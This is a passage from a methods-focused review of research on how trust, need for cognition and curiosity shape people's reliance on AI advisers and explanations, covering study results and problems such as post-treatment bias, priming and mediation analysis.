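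But Jones and colleagues reached a different conclusion by comparing odds rather than percentage points. A discussion multiplied the odds of persuasion by about 6 if the adviser had a good record and by about 4 if it had a bad one. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.566). They therefore treat the adviser's record and its arguments as separate influences that add together.

Both calculations are legitimate. If each group had about 52 people, the 27-point difference between 42 and 15 is roughly two and a half times its standard error, which would make it statistically significant. The study's secondary measure, how far people's confidence moved, gave a borderline result in the same direction (p = 0.049). Percentage points are more useful to a tax authority that wants to know how many extra people will act on a mistake. Odds are often better for studying how two influences combine,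 because a percentage that starts at 6% has less room to fall than one that starts at 25%. Whether trust changes the effect of reasons can therefore depend on the scale, so researchers should choose one before they see the results.

Besides giving reasons, the adviser in a discussion could also answer objections, repeat itself or flatter the participant, and any of these could explain part of the difference between discussions and hints. The adviser's record was also unusually simple. If an adviser is always wrong about questions with two answers, people can still use its advice by choosing the opposite.

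The reasons did help some people notice errors. In the first four discussions of the third experiment, among people who didn't learn the correct answers, the adviser persuaded 81% of those it disagreed with when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. For hints, which came without reasons, the figures were 25% and 32%, so people couldn't tell true hints from false ones. People given reasons did better here than with Theta, perhaps because they had already given confident answers to these questions and could compare the arguments with them. Yet those who had resisted several false arguments didn't conclude that the adviser was unreliable, and were no more sceptical in the last discussion.

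Trust in these advisers also seems to have started high. The fourth experiment had 263 decision-makers and used GPT-5. In the first discussion, before the model had any record, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers. By the last discussion, the model persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. A good record could add little to such a high starting point, so most of the effect came from people losing trust in an adviser that had made mistakes.

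Human advisers with a good record persuaded 51% of people, only slightly more than the 45% persuaded by those who had been right half the time. One possible reason is that their explanations were poor. Even when they argued for the right answer, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with about 5% of the model's. One adviser told a participant that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. People may not give an adviser much credit for a right answer if the reasons sound wrong. If so, trust affects how people respond to explanations, and the explanations also affect how trust grows.

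### When stated trust and behaviour disagree

So far, stated trust and reliance have mostly risen and fallen together, but not always. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people advised by the adviser that was always wrong rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7, although it had just persuaded 61% of them. These results conflict less than they seem to, because people had been so unsure of their first answers that about 40% would have been expected to switch by chance. In the second experiment, people thought the adviser that was always right had made fewer mistakes than the others, but they followed all three equally often.

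In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) compared stated trust and reliance more directly. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI adviser predicted 11 of the 15 outcomes correctly. Some people saw its advice at once, while others had to make their own prediction first. Half of all participants also saw the three facts about the student that supported the advice. At the end, everyone completed a trust questionnaire.

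Stated trust had a correlation of 0.25 with how often people agreed with the advice and, among those who had predicted first, with how often they switched after a disagreement. This means that differences in stated trust account for about 6% of the differences in each behaviour. The tax study found a correlation of about 0.7 between trust and ratings of explanations, but participants there gave both in the same survey.

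Spillner and colleagues conclude that stated trust and reliance are distinct and that researchers should measure both. That is good advice, but 0.25 probably understates the connection, because 15 decisions are too few to show how much a person tends to rely on the adviser. On average, people agreed with it 73.3% of the time, and the standard deviation between people was 12.5 points. If everyone had exactly the same 73.3% chance of agreeing each time, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of:

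√(0.733 × 0.267 / 15) = 0.114, or 11.4 points

Most of the measured variation between people could therefore be due to chance, which trust can't predict. Chance would account for somewhat less of it if some students were easier to judge than others. If each person had judged 150 students, the same relationship between trust and reliance would probably have produced a noticeably higher correlation.

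Explanations affected people's reported trust in the adviser more clearly than their reliance on it. Average trust was higher with explanations than without among people who had predicted first (3.34 vs. 3.20 out of 5), but lower among those who saw the advice at once (3.09 vs. 3.25). The researchers suggest that people trust an adviser more when its reasons confirm their own thinking, which they can only notice if they have already thought about the case. Explanations had no detectable effect on agreement or overreliance in either group. People who felt they knew more about the subject reported more trust but relied on the adviser no more than others.

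Because the trust questionnaire came last, people's reliance on the adviser could have affected their trust in it, as well as the reverse. A person who kept agreeing with the adviser may have concluded that she trusted it. Some people may also have trusted the adviser because they noticed that it usually agreed with them.

Researchers can see who switches only if they ask people for a prediction first, but asking may also change how people behave. In a study by Spillner and colleagues, people who predicted first accepted more wrong advice, although the researchers had expected them to be more careful. Studies that measure reliance by counting switches, including Srinivasan and Thomason's, may therefore find more overreliance than people would show with an ordinary chatbot, which answers straight away.

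### Does a general readiness to trust predict reliance?

The trust in these experiments was mostly learned trust in one adviser. There is less evidence about propensity to trust, but it suggests that this propensity predicts what people say better than what they do.

In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), participants checked facts with help from an AI system, and those with a higher propensity to trust also expressed more trust in the system. The researchers measured both with parts of Körber's questionnaire, so some of the link may come from people responding similarly to similar statements. Srinivasan and Thomason cite earlier studies in which propensity to trust did not predict how much people relied on an AI's advice.

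A weak effect would be easy to miss. Suppose that propensity to trust correlates at 0.4 with trust in a particular chatbot, that this trust correlates at 0.25 with reliance, and that propensity affects reliance only through that trust. Propensity and reliance would then correlate at 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. A study needs nearly 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, which is more than any of the experiments described here had. Testing whether an explanation affects trusting and wary people differently would usually take even more people.

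## Does wanting to know why make people more careful?

A taxpayer who badly wants to know why her refund is late might read a chatbot's reply more carefully than someone who doesn't care. According to the reply, her income statement for March is missing. She remembers uploading it, finds the confirmation email and asks the chatbot to check again. But her curiosity could also make her less careful. After two months without an explanation, she might be so relieved to get one that she never looks for the email.

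The two predictions differ over what satisfies curiosity. Curious readers should catch more errors if they accept only a reason that fits the facts, but they may catch fewer if any plausible reason will do. Each prediction could be true of different people. Readers with deprivation curiosity, who want to relieve the discomfort of not knowing, seem more likely to stop at the first answer than readers with interest curiosity, who enjoy finding out.

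Whether curiosity makes people more careful may also depend on why they want the explanation. Beretta and Rinzivillo distinguish wanting to act better, to feel better and to understand better. A taxpayer who wants to act better needs to know which document to send. She is likely to check the reply if a mistake would mean another month's wait, and to lose interest if there is nothing she can do. One who wants to feel better may be satisfied by a reassuring reply, and may avoid checking it for fear of worse news. One who wants to understand better is likely to notice that the reply conflicts with her memory of uploading the statement, and may still wonder about it after the money arrives. All three could rate their curiosity 7 out of 7, so the rating alone would not show which motive a person had.

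There is little direct evidence on whether curiosity makes people more careful. Liquin and Lombrozo showed that curiosity predicts which answers people choose to read, and the tax study found a weak link between curiosity and ratings of explanations, but neither tested whether curious readers notice mistakes. The studies below measured need for cognition, compared empty explanations with useful ones, or recorded whether people looked at the reasons and sources behind an answer, but none measured curiosity.

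### People who enjoy thinking

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed how 199 people made meals healthier. For each photo of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. They usually had help from a simulated AI, which was not a language model. For a quarter of the photos, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photo could see that it left out, say, the rice.

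Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first. The researchers hoped these three designs would make people think. They expected those who chose first to be curious about why the AI disagreed with them, but didn't measure this curiosity. The three designs produced no significant differences in performance.

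Halfway through, participants answered four questions about need for cognition, and the researchers later divided them into a higher and a lower half. This is how each half chose the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong (the figures are adjusted averages, so the rows don't add up to exactly 100%):

| Need for cognition | When people saw the explanation | Right choice | Followed the AI | Other mistake |
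|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | At once | 8% | 77% | 16% |
| Higher | After a step to make them think | 29% | 57% | 15% |
| Lower | At once | 9% | 50% | 38% |
| Lower | After a step to make them think | 26% | 37% | 39% |

When the explanation appeared at once, the half of participants who most enjoyed thinking (those with a higher "need for cognition") were no better at catching the AI's errors, and they followed its wrong suggestions far more often. The other half weren't more sceptical, since they were right just as rarely, but they made more mistakes that didn't come from the AI. Across all the photos, people with a higher need for cognition found the right ingredient 67% of the time, compared with 44% for the others. People who worked without the AI chose correctly in 49% of the photos that it got wrong, so many participants could probably have caught these errors if they had looked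 for themselves.

The evidence is weak for Buçinca and colleagues' conclusion that the steps to make people think mainly helped those who already enjoyed thinking. The steps reduced agreement with wrong suggestions by 20 percentage points in the half of participants who enjoyed thinking more, and by 13 points in the other half. Only the first reduction was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two reductions differ. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the difference at 7 points, give or take 11. The gains in right choices were also similar, at 21 and 17 points. On a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, the first half improved from 2% to 11% and the second from 3% to about 6%, but the difference between these gains is less than twice its standard error.

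Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they expect to gain by checking. In five experiments with 731 people, a simulated AI predicted which of four exits led out of a maze and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall when the answer was wrong. Highlighting reduced overreliance in large mazes, which are hard to solve alone, but not detectably in small or medium ones. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation, presumably because following it through the maze took so much effort.

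The researchers expected explanations in the large mazes to mainly help people with a lower need for cognition, because people who enjoy thinking would check the AI's answer anyway. They found no clear sign of this among the 170 people who did the large mazes. The estimate was 0.35, with a 95% interval from −0.76 to 1.49, so an effect in either direction remains possible. In medium mazes, explanations did make less difference as need for cognition rose, but the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. They suggest that the large mazes may have been so hard that nearly everyone relied on the AI.

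Changes to the task had clearer effects. Overreliance fell when participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent. When the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed the wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. This suggests that a link to the taxpayer's list of uploaded documents may help her more than a strong wish to know. Curiosity could still increase what she expects to gain from checking, as a bonus would, but only if she thinks checking will help her find the reason.

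The evidence from a real language model comes from Jones and colleagues, whose advisers argued for right or wrong answers to reasoning questions. In an unplanned analysis of their first three experiments, the persuasion rate was 3.9 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in people's need for cognition. If advisers persuaded 60% of people with an average need for cognition, they would persuade about 56% of those one standard deviation above average and 64% of those one below.

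Need for cognition was one of ten traits in a questionnaire about susceptibility to persuasion. After correction for testing all ten, it was still significantly associated with how far people's confidence moved (p = 0.009), while its association with whether they switched answers fell just short of significance (p = 0.054). People who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability were more often right before the discussion, but they were no harder to persuade. Jones and colleagues suggest that resisting a fluent, detailed argument depends more on willingness to think it through than on knowing the subject.

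Being hard to persuade is different from catching errors. The 3.9 points are an average over true and false arguments, and the analysis doesn't show whether people who enjoy thinking resisted the false ones more. If they resisted both equally, and the adviser was right nine times in ten, then over 100 disagreements a person one standard deviation higher in the trait would miss about 3.5 more correct answers and avoid only about 0.4 more wrong ones, so her greater independence would make her wrong more often.

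The timing of the questionnaires may also have affected the answers. Jones and colleagues and Vasconcelos and colleagues measured need for cognition at the end, and Buçinca and colleagues measured it halfway through the task. Someone who has just given in to an adviser five times may be less inclined to say that she enjoys thinking hard, even though need for cognition is supposed to be stable.

### Explanations that explain nothing

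If any plausible reason will satisfy a curious reader, an explanation with no information might work as well as a good one. Psychologists call such explanations placebic. The idea comes from experiments in the 1970s in which people accepted an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested this with chess puzzles. In a practice session, an AI assistant recommended the best move whenever a participant chose a wrong move. One group saw only the recommended move. A second group also saw an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third saw a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote both kinds of explanation themselves. Participants then solved more puzzles without help.

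In this test, the useful explanations led to better scores than the empty ones, 0.129 against 0.102 on a measure that combined speed and accuracy. The group with no explanations scored 0.110, which wasn't significantly different from either of the other groups. Satisfaction with the assistant didn't differ significantly between the groups, but only 96 people completed the survey, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

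In a larger experiment from *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the age at which imaginary Americans should start claiming their public pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best age. The empty explanations added only that this age would bring in the most money. The useful ones gave a reason, for example that someone likely to live long should claim later to get larger monthly payments.

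In the test that followed, people who had read useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for those who had read empty explanations and 2.87 for those who had read none. Yet the two groups that had read explanations were about equally satisfied with the assistant. The researchers could narrowly rule out a difference of half a point or more on a seven-point scale (p = 0.048).

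This supports the second prediction less than it seems to. Only one of the three statements in the satisfaction score mentioned explanations, while the other two were about enjoying the assistant and working with it. People rated the useful explanations slightly higher for helping them understand. That difference wasn't significant (p = 0.091), but the study couldn't show that the two kinds were equal either.

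People who gave the explanations more credit made smaller errors in the test (a correlation of −0.32 between credit and error). This suggests they had some sense of whether the explanations had helped. But they rated the explanations after seeing their errors in the test, so those who did well may have credited the explanations because of their scores.

If an empty explanation makes people feel that they know the reason, it should satisfy them more than no explanation. Shymanski and colleagues expected this in both experiments but found it in neither. In the pension experiment, they could compare the groups only on satisfaction with the practice session, because people who got no explanations had none to rate. In the chess experiment, most of the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared, which may have annoyed people enough to hide any gain in satisfaction.

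Earlier results on empty explanations are mixed too. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study of a nutrition app in which empty explanations raised trust as much as real ones did. In another study they cite, empty explanations reduced people's uncertainty when they seemed to come from a human but not from a machine.

None of these experiments shows whether curious people are easier or harder to satisfy. A participant who has to choose a pension age for a stranger may want the bonus and not care about the reason. To test the prediction, researchers would need to find out who wanted the reason and whether an empty explanation satisfied those people more than the others.

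### When people can choose whether to look

People's choices may show more about what they want to know if they have to ask for the reasons or open the sources themselves.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, gave 68 people a language model's answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. One group saw the model's reasoning at once, one saw it after a short delay, and one had to press a button to see it. The three groups accepted similar shares of the answers (89%, 95% and 88%) and had similar levels of trust. Each group had only 22 or 23 people, so the button could still have raised or lowered acceptance by as much as ten percentage points. The researchers don't report how often people pressed the button, which would have been the best sign of curiosity in the experiment.

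They also put mistakes into some of the reasoning. In the Miami example, the flawed reasoning placed the city in California but still reached the correct answer, that it isn't on the West Coast. People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. A final sentence about the model's certainty had a slightly larger effect. People accepted 96% of answers when that sentence expressed certainty and 84% when it expressed uncertainty.

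Many participants said they had used the reasoning to check the model's logic, and the eight-point drop suggests that some did. But checking the reasoning can also lead people to reject correct answers. Anyone who rejected the Miami answer because of its reasoning had noticed a real mistake, but the answer was correct. One participant said that on unfamiliar topics the reasoning "helped me feel more confident", which sounds more like wanting reassurance than wanting to understand.

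People are probably more curious about questions they have chosen themselves. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were web pages relevant to the answer, and for others they were random pages from other people's questions. Participants could see a page's address by hovering over its citation number, and they rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

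Participants looked at the citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. Of the 197 people who received citations, 83 looked at least once. If everyone had been equally likely to look, about 127 would have done so over ten answers. Some people were therefore more inclined to check than others, as with the clicks on sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Part of the difference comes from the design, since people with five citations looked more often than people with one.

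Citations raised trust even when they were random, and five citations raised it no more than one did. Most people never looked at the sources, so they can't have been responding to them. Seeing a citation seems to reassure people that somebody could check the answer. When people did look at random citations, their trust averaged 7.55, about the same as for answers without citations (7.73).

People who looked at the citations also reported less trust. Ding and colleagues read this as a sign that doubtful people check, in line with a theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them. It is also plausible that looking lowered trust, because a person who asks about the moon and finds a link to a recipe has good reason to trust the answer less. The researchers controlled for random citations, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, since only people who looked could discover that the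 pages were irrelevant. Even if doubt does come first, the result doesn't show that curiosity makes people check.

Studying ordinary conversations avoids the artificial tasks but makes users' motives even harder to identify. In the real chats they collected, Biswas and Lin found that users checked or challenged the model in 28.7% of replies to a claim or recommendation they could have checked. Checking included asking for evidence, the basis for a claim or confirmation that it was right. The figure leaves out users who read the answer and never replied, including those who were satisfied and those who checked it elsewhere.

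The setting probably affects how often people question an answer. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants had to discuss each question with an adviser, and they asked probing questions in about half the conversations. That percentage isn't directly comparable with the percentage of people who look at a citation, because the two acts are different. Still, it would be risky to infer how curious people are from how often they check in a single setting.

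Users may also have no source to check. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the relevant answers invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, while only 1.33% contained a written web address. The records may not include every link users saw, but a reader who wanted to see the evidence would often have had to ask the model that made the claim.

Checking and challenging were concentrated in some conversations. After Biswas and Lin accounted for differences between conversations, the link between questioning one answer and questioning the next was much weaker. This pattern could reflect a lasting habit of checking, like the one the mouse movements suggest, but it could also reflect a difficult topic or a run of bad answers. The researchers had no measure of users' traits that could distinguish between these explanations.

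## When should trust and curiosity be measured?

Researchers who want to treat trust or curiosity as a background factor should measure it before anyone reads the explanation. Reading the explanation may change both attitudes, and a later score would then partly reflect that change. The business-process and tax studies measured both attitudes only afterwards, so their scores can't show how trusting or curious readers were beforehand.

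Most studies of trust in AI can't show whether trust changes, because they measure it only once. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review, found that this was true of 88 of the 128 most cited articles.

### Do explanations change trust?

In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 people to adjust an imaginary egg-cooking machine to produce a perfect soft-boiled egg. An optimisation program suggested settings that were not quite right, and participants had five attempts to correct them. They cooked three eggs with only the suggested settings, then three more with an explanation of which settings to change. Each participant received the explanation as a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text by GPT-4.

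Participants completed Körber's trust questionnaire after each set of three simulated eggs. Their average total rose from 58.6 to 61.2, on a scale from 19 to 95. Their average score for propensity to trust also rose, from 2.8 to 3.0 out of 5. That rise was statistically significant, though the averages for the three formats suggest it was closer to 0.1. It is surprising that the task changed what people said about automated systems in general, even slightly, because propensity is supposed to be an attitude they bring with them.

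The explanations may not have caused this. The eggs without explanations always came first, so people had more practice by the time they saw an explanation. More of their eggs were also turning out perfect by then (54%, up from 29%). In a study that randomly assigns people to see an explanation or not, practice would affect both groups alike, so it would do little to bias the comparison. But even then, if an explanation helps people succeed, and success makes them more trusting, a trust score from the end of the study depends on the explanation.

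Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, provide better evidence because they randomised the order. They showed 128 people seven charts about predictive models, such as a heatmap that marked a suspected fault on a circuit board. Everyone saw each chart once on its own and once with an explanation from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. With the explanation, people rated their own understanding 0.35 points higher and their trust 0.26 points higher, both on five-point scales. The trust question was about the predictive model's output, not GPT-5.6 Sol. In the refund case, this would be like asking the taxpayer whether she trusts the tax authority's decision more after the chatbot has explained it.

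Because people rated every chart twice, some may have guessed that the text was supposed to help. But trust rose for all seven charts, and it rose by a similar amount (0.30) in an earlier run with 63 other people and explanations written by GPT-4o.

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), explanations did not significantly affect trust. Thirty people judged plans for a robot that moved balls between rooms. A conventional planning program was always right, while the language model's plans were right half the time. Participants learned only whether some of the language model's plans were correct, but for others they also learned why, for example that the robot had never moved one of the balls.

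With 30 people, the study could easily have missed a difference of half a point on its seven-point scale. Also, half of the explanations described a mistake, which is a reason to trust the planner less and could have cancelled out any gain in trust from the other half.

In Chen and colleagues' study, participants' trust in the conventional planning program rose from 5.68 to 6.27 once they learned whether its plans were correct. After using each planner, they also responded to six statements about propensity to trust, in which the researchers had replaced "machines" with the planner's name, as in "My tendency to trust Planner A is high". Responses to four of the six differed significantly between planners, largely in line with how often each planner was right. With this wording, the statements measure trust in one planner after use, so a researcher who adjusted for them would be adjusting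 for an effect of using the planner.

### Do explanations change curiosity?

There is less direct evidence about curiosity. Kim and colleagues found that people asked far fewer follow-up questions when a correct answer came with an explanation, which is the clearest sign that explanations satisfy curiosity. A researcher who measured curiosity after the explanation might conclude that the people who received it were less curious to begin with.

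An explanation could also make people more curious by revealing a gap in their knowledge they hadn't noticed. The first-time filer may start to wonder about his late refund only when the chatbot tells him the authority is still waiting for a document.

*The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021) studied how people's existing knowledge affects their response to explanations. Its 750 participants watched a chatbot diagnose either migraine or temporal arteritis, a less familiar disease, and give one of three kinds of explanation or none. Woodcock and colleagues conclude that the kind of explanation matters more for trust when people have a greater need for information. The evidence for this is weak, because the differences between explanations were not significant for either disease (p = 0.65 for migraine, p = 0.09 for arteritis). The researchers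 also didn't measure whether the explanations changed participants' curiosity.

Since an explanation could satisfy one reader and intrigue another, researchers can't correct a late curiosity score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

### How a late score creates a false effect

Suppose researchers randomly divide 200 people into two groups of 100. Both groups see the chatbot's answer about the late refund, and one group also sees an explanation. Everyone then reports high or low trust and decides whether to accept the answer. Each group contains the same three kinds of people (the numbers are invented):

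| Kind of person | Number in each group | Accept the answer | Trust score without explanation | Trust score with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 40 | 90% | high | high |
| Wary | 40 | 20% | low | low |
| Undecided | 20 | 50% | low | high |

The explanation changes what undecided people say about their trust, but not whether anyone accepts the answer. In each group, 36 trusting, 8 wary and 10 undecided people accept it, a total of 54. A comparison of the two totals correctly shows no effect on acceptance.

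Now suppose the researchers try to improve the comparison by looking at people with equal trust scores:

| Trust score | Accept without explanation | Accept with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | 36 of 40 (90%) | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Low | 18 of 60 (30%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |

The explanation now seems to make both high and low scorers less likely to accept the answer. An analysis of covariance that adjusts for trust would estimate the drop at about 12 percentage points.

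This drop appears because the explanation moves the undecided people from the low scorers to the high scorers. They accept less often than trusting people but more often than wary people, so their move lowers the average in both groups.

More participants wouldn't remove the false effect. With 10,000 people in each group, the percentages would be the same, and the effect would only look more certain. The error can also make explanations look better. If the explanation had lowered the trust that undecided people reported from high to low, it would have seemed to increase acceptance.

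If the researchers had asked about trust first, the undecided people would have had low scores in both groups. Acceptance would then have been 90% among high scorers and 30% among low scorers, with or without the explanation.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, call this error post-treatment bias. The "treatment" is whatever the researchers vary, here the explanation. They show the bias in real data from an experiment about Allison Eid, then a judge on Colorado's supreme court. About 1,200 people read her biography, and half of them also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Reading this lowered their willingness to keep her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale.

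The researchers then adjusted for how far each person's politics seemed to be from the judge's, which they had estimated partly from a question asked after the biography. The effect shrank to 0.06 and was no longer significant. When they split people by this distance, the endorsement seemed to raise support by 0.26 among those who felt close to her and lower it by 0.46 among the rest. Trump's endorsement had made the judge look more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading about it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without reading about it. A refund study that splits readers by a trust score measured late could go wrong in the same way.

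The mistake is common even among specialists in experiments. Montgomery and colleagues examined 75 articles with experiments in three leading political science journals. In 35 of them, researchers had adjusted for, or selected participants by, something the treatment could have affected. In nine of those 35, the reported results showed that the treatment had affected it.

Even if average trust is about the same in both groups, a trust score taken after the explanation may not be safe to adjust for. For example, an explanation could raise trust in ten wary readers and lower it by the same amount in ten trusting ones. The averages would match, but the high scorers in the two groups would be different kinds of people. Excluding people based on what they do or say after the explanation causes the same problem, for example if researchers analyse only readers who later say they were curious, or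 drop those who fail a later attention check.

### The objection to asking first

Asking people about their trust or curiosity can change how they respond, an effect called priming. A taxpayer who has just rated a statement about being careful with unfamiliar automated systems may read the chatbot's reply more suspiciously than she would outside the study. Asking how curious she is may make her notice that she doesn't know why her refund is late.

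Priming people with early questions is usually less of a problem than measuring late, because a late score can distort the comparison between groups. Both groups answer the same early questions, so the comparison between them is still fair. However, the results may only show how explanations affect people who have just been thinking about trust, when the researchers wanted to know about people who haven't.

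Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*, calculated how much of each bias it would take to overturn a result. They used an experiment in Kenya by Horowitz and Klaus, in which some people heard a campaign speech that mentioned land rights and others heard one that didn't. Participants also said how secure they felt about their land, either before or after the speech, with the order chosen at random. With either order, the land rights speech seemed to help the candidate much more among people who felt insecure about their land.

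If people were asked about their land after the speech, the data couldn't establish even the direction of this difference if the speech changed the answers of more than about 7% of them. If they were asked before the speech, priming would have to change support for the candidate among about 20% of them to create the same problem. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the second is based on the assumption that priming pushes everyone in the same direction. Neither accounts for sampling error, which was large in a study of 375 people.

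Several studies suggest that priming effects are often small. Blackwell and colleagues describe a study in which Sheagley and Clifford asked some people about their attitudes just before an experiment and others in an earlier survey. The results were similar. *Where to place sensitive questions* reports that measures of prejudice gave much the same results wherever they came in a survey, and suggests that asking before the treatment may be best.

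Even asking the outcome question before the treatment seems safe. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found in 2021 that this didn't bias the estimated effects and made them much more precise. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* tested the practice again in six classic political science experiments with 13,163 American adults and concluded that it suits even extremely short surveys.

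All of these studies are about politics, where many people have held their views for years. Someone who has never thought about whether she trusts chatbots may be easier to influence with a question, so researchers should still take precautions.

For propensity to trust, the best precaution is to ask about it in a separate session, days or weeks before participants see the explanation. They are then less likely to connect the questions with the explanation, though some won't come back for the second session and some attitudes may change in the meantime.

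This doesn't work for curiosity about one late refund, because people can't be curious about a case they haven't seen. Researchers should describe the delay, ask how much people want to know the reason, and only then show the chatbot's reply. They can add filler items, which are questions meant to hide the study's purpose. If participants also rate their curiosity about a missing $100 and a new question on the tax form, the late refund will stand out less. Fillers can't remove priming entirely, since people still have to think about how curious they are.

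A third option is to measure trust and curiosity before the explanation for a random half of the participants and after it for the rest. If the explanation has the same effect on acceptance in both halves, priming is probably not a serious problem. But the difference between the effects in the two halves has twice the standard error of the effect in the whole sample, so this check will detect only strong priming. The design also leaves half of the participants without a score from before the explanation. It therefore makes more sense in a pilot study, one of the uses that Blackwell and colleagues recommend.

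### When a later measurement is right

Researchers have to measure trust after the explanation to find out whether the explanation changed it. Trust is then an outcome, as it was for Truss and colleagues, that they can compare between people who did and didn't see an explanation. An earlier score is still useful because people start with different levels of trust. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of how the design of an AI system affects people's decisions, asked about trust both before and after the task. The early questions were about AI systems in general, since people can't rate a particular system they haven't used. In a refund study, participants could instead give their first rating after reading a few of the chatbot's replies without explanations.

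Researchers also need a later measurement if they think trust is a mediator, meaning that the explanation increases people's trust and the increased trust leads them to accept the answer. They should measure trust after the explanation but before the decision, because accepting an answer may itself lead people to report more trust.

Mediation analysis divides the effect of an explanation into an indirect part, which passes through the mediator, and a direct part, which doesn't. Truss and colleagues used it to test whether explanations raised trust by improving people's sense of understanding. Explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.351 points, and each extra point of understanding went with 0.682 more points of trust. The indirect effect is the product of these numbers:

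0.351 × 0.682 = 0.239

Explanations had a total effect on trust of 0.255, of which only 0.016 was direct. They seem to have increased trust almost entirely by making people feel that they understood.

Random assignment justifies the estimate of the total effect, but not this division of it, because nobody randomly assigned people to understand more or less. Researchers have to assume that they have measured and adjusted for everything else that affects both the mediator and the outcome. This is part of an assumption known as sequential ignorability. Montgomery and colleagues point out that it essentially means assuming that the problem of unmeasured causes doesn't exist.

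The assumption is false in the invented refund study. The explanation raised the share of people with high trust scores from 40% to 60%. Among people in the same group, high scorers accepted the answer about 58 percentage points more often than low scorers. A researcher running a mediation analysis would multiply 0.20 by 58 and conclude that the explanation raised acceptance by about 12 points through trust. Since the total effect was zero, the researcher would also estimate a direct effect of about −12 points. Neither effect exists, because trusting people were more willing to accept the answer from the start, and the explanation raised undecided people's trust scores without changing what they did.

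Truss and colleagues compared each person's ratings with and without explanations, which removed lasting differences between people, such as a habit of giving high ratings. But other features of the explanations could still have affected the ratings. Fluent text may lead someone who enjoys it to rate both understanding and trust higher. The explanation of the circuit-board heatmap also included the finding that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which gives even someone who can't read the heatmap a reason to trust the system. And since people rated understanding and trust together, some may have felt that they understood the model because they trusted it. Truss and colleagues caution that they measured understanding but didn't manipulate it, and that people may have had only an illusion of understanding.

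Stronger evidence would require researchers to change the mediator separately from the explanation. In a refund study, they could randomly choose which participants learn that the chatbot had been right in the past and, independently, which participants see an explanation of its current answer. Montgomery and colleagues warn that such experiments are very difficult, because whatever changes the mediator must not affect the outcome in any other way. For example, a good record might also make the taxpayer less sure of her own judgement, which would make her more likely to accept the answer whether or not she trusts the chatbot. Researchers who can't run such an experiment can at least calculate how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to explain their result.

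## How should trust and curiosity enter the analysis?

When researchers measure trust and curiosity before anyone reads the chatbot's reply, how they should use the scores depends on who decided which people would see an explanation. If the researchers decided at random, the groups are already comparable, and adjusting for the scores mainly makes the comparison more precise. If people decided for themselves, researchers have to use the scores to adjust for differences between those who read the explanation and those who didn't, and this adjustment is rarely enough.

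### What adjustment adds to a randomised study

Random assignment balances trust and curiosity on average, but the groups in any one study will differ a little by chance. With 100 people per group, average trust will typically differ by about 0.14 standard deviations. If trust correlates at 0.3 with ratings of the reply, this shifts the difference in ratings by only about 0.04 standard deviations. The standard error already accounts for such shifts, and the result is unbiased even if researchers ignore trust.

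Adjusting for trust removes some of the variation that hides the effect. If trust has a correlation of r with ratings within each group, then:

unexplained variance = (1 − r²) × original variance

Borm, Fransen and Lemmens (2007), in *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance*, show that the number of participants a study needs falls by the same factor. In their example, a trial of arthritis drugs has to detect a difference of 0.6 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.2. Without adjustment, it needs 126 patients to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A refund study would need the same number of readers if its ratings varied as much and the explanation raised them by 0.6 points:

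| Correlation between covariate and rating | 1 − r² | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 126 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 115 |
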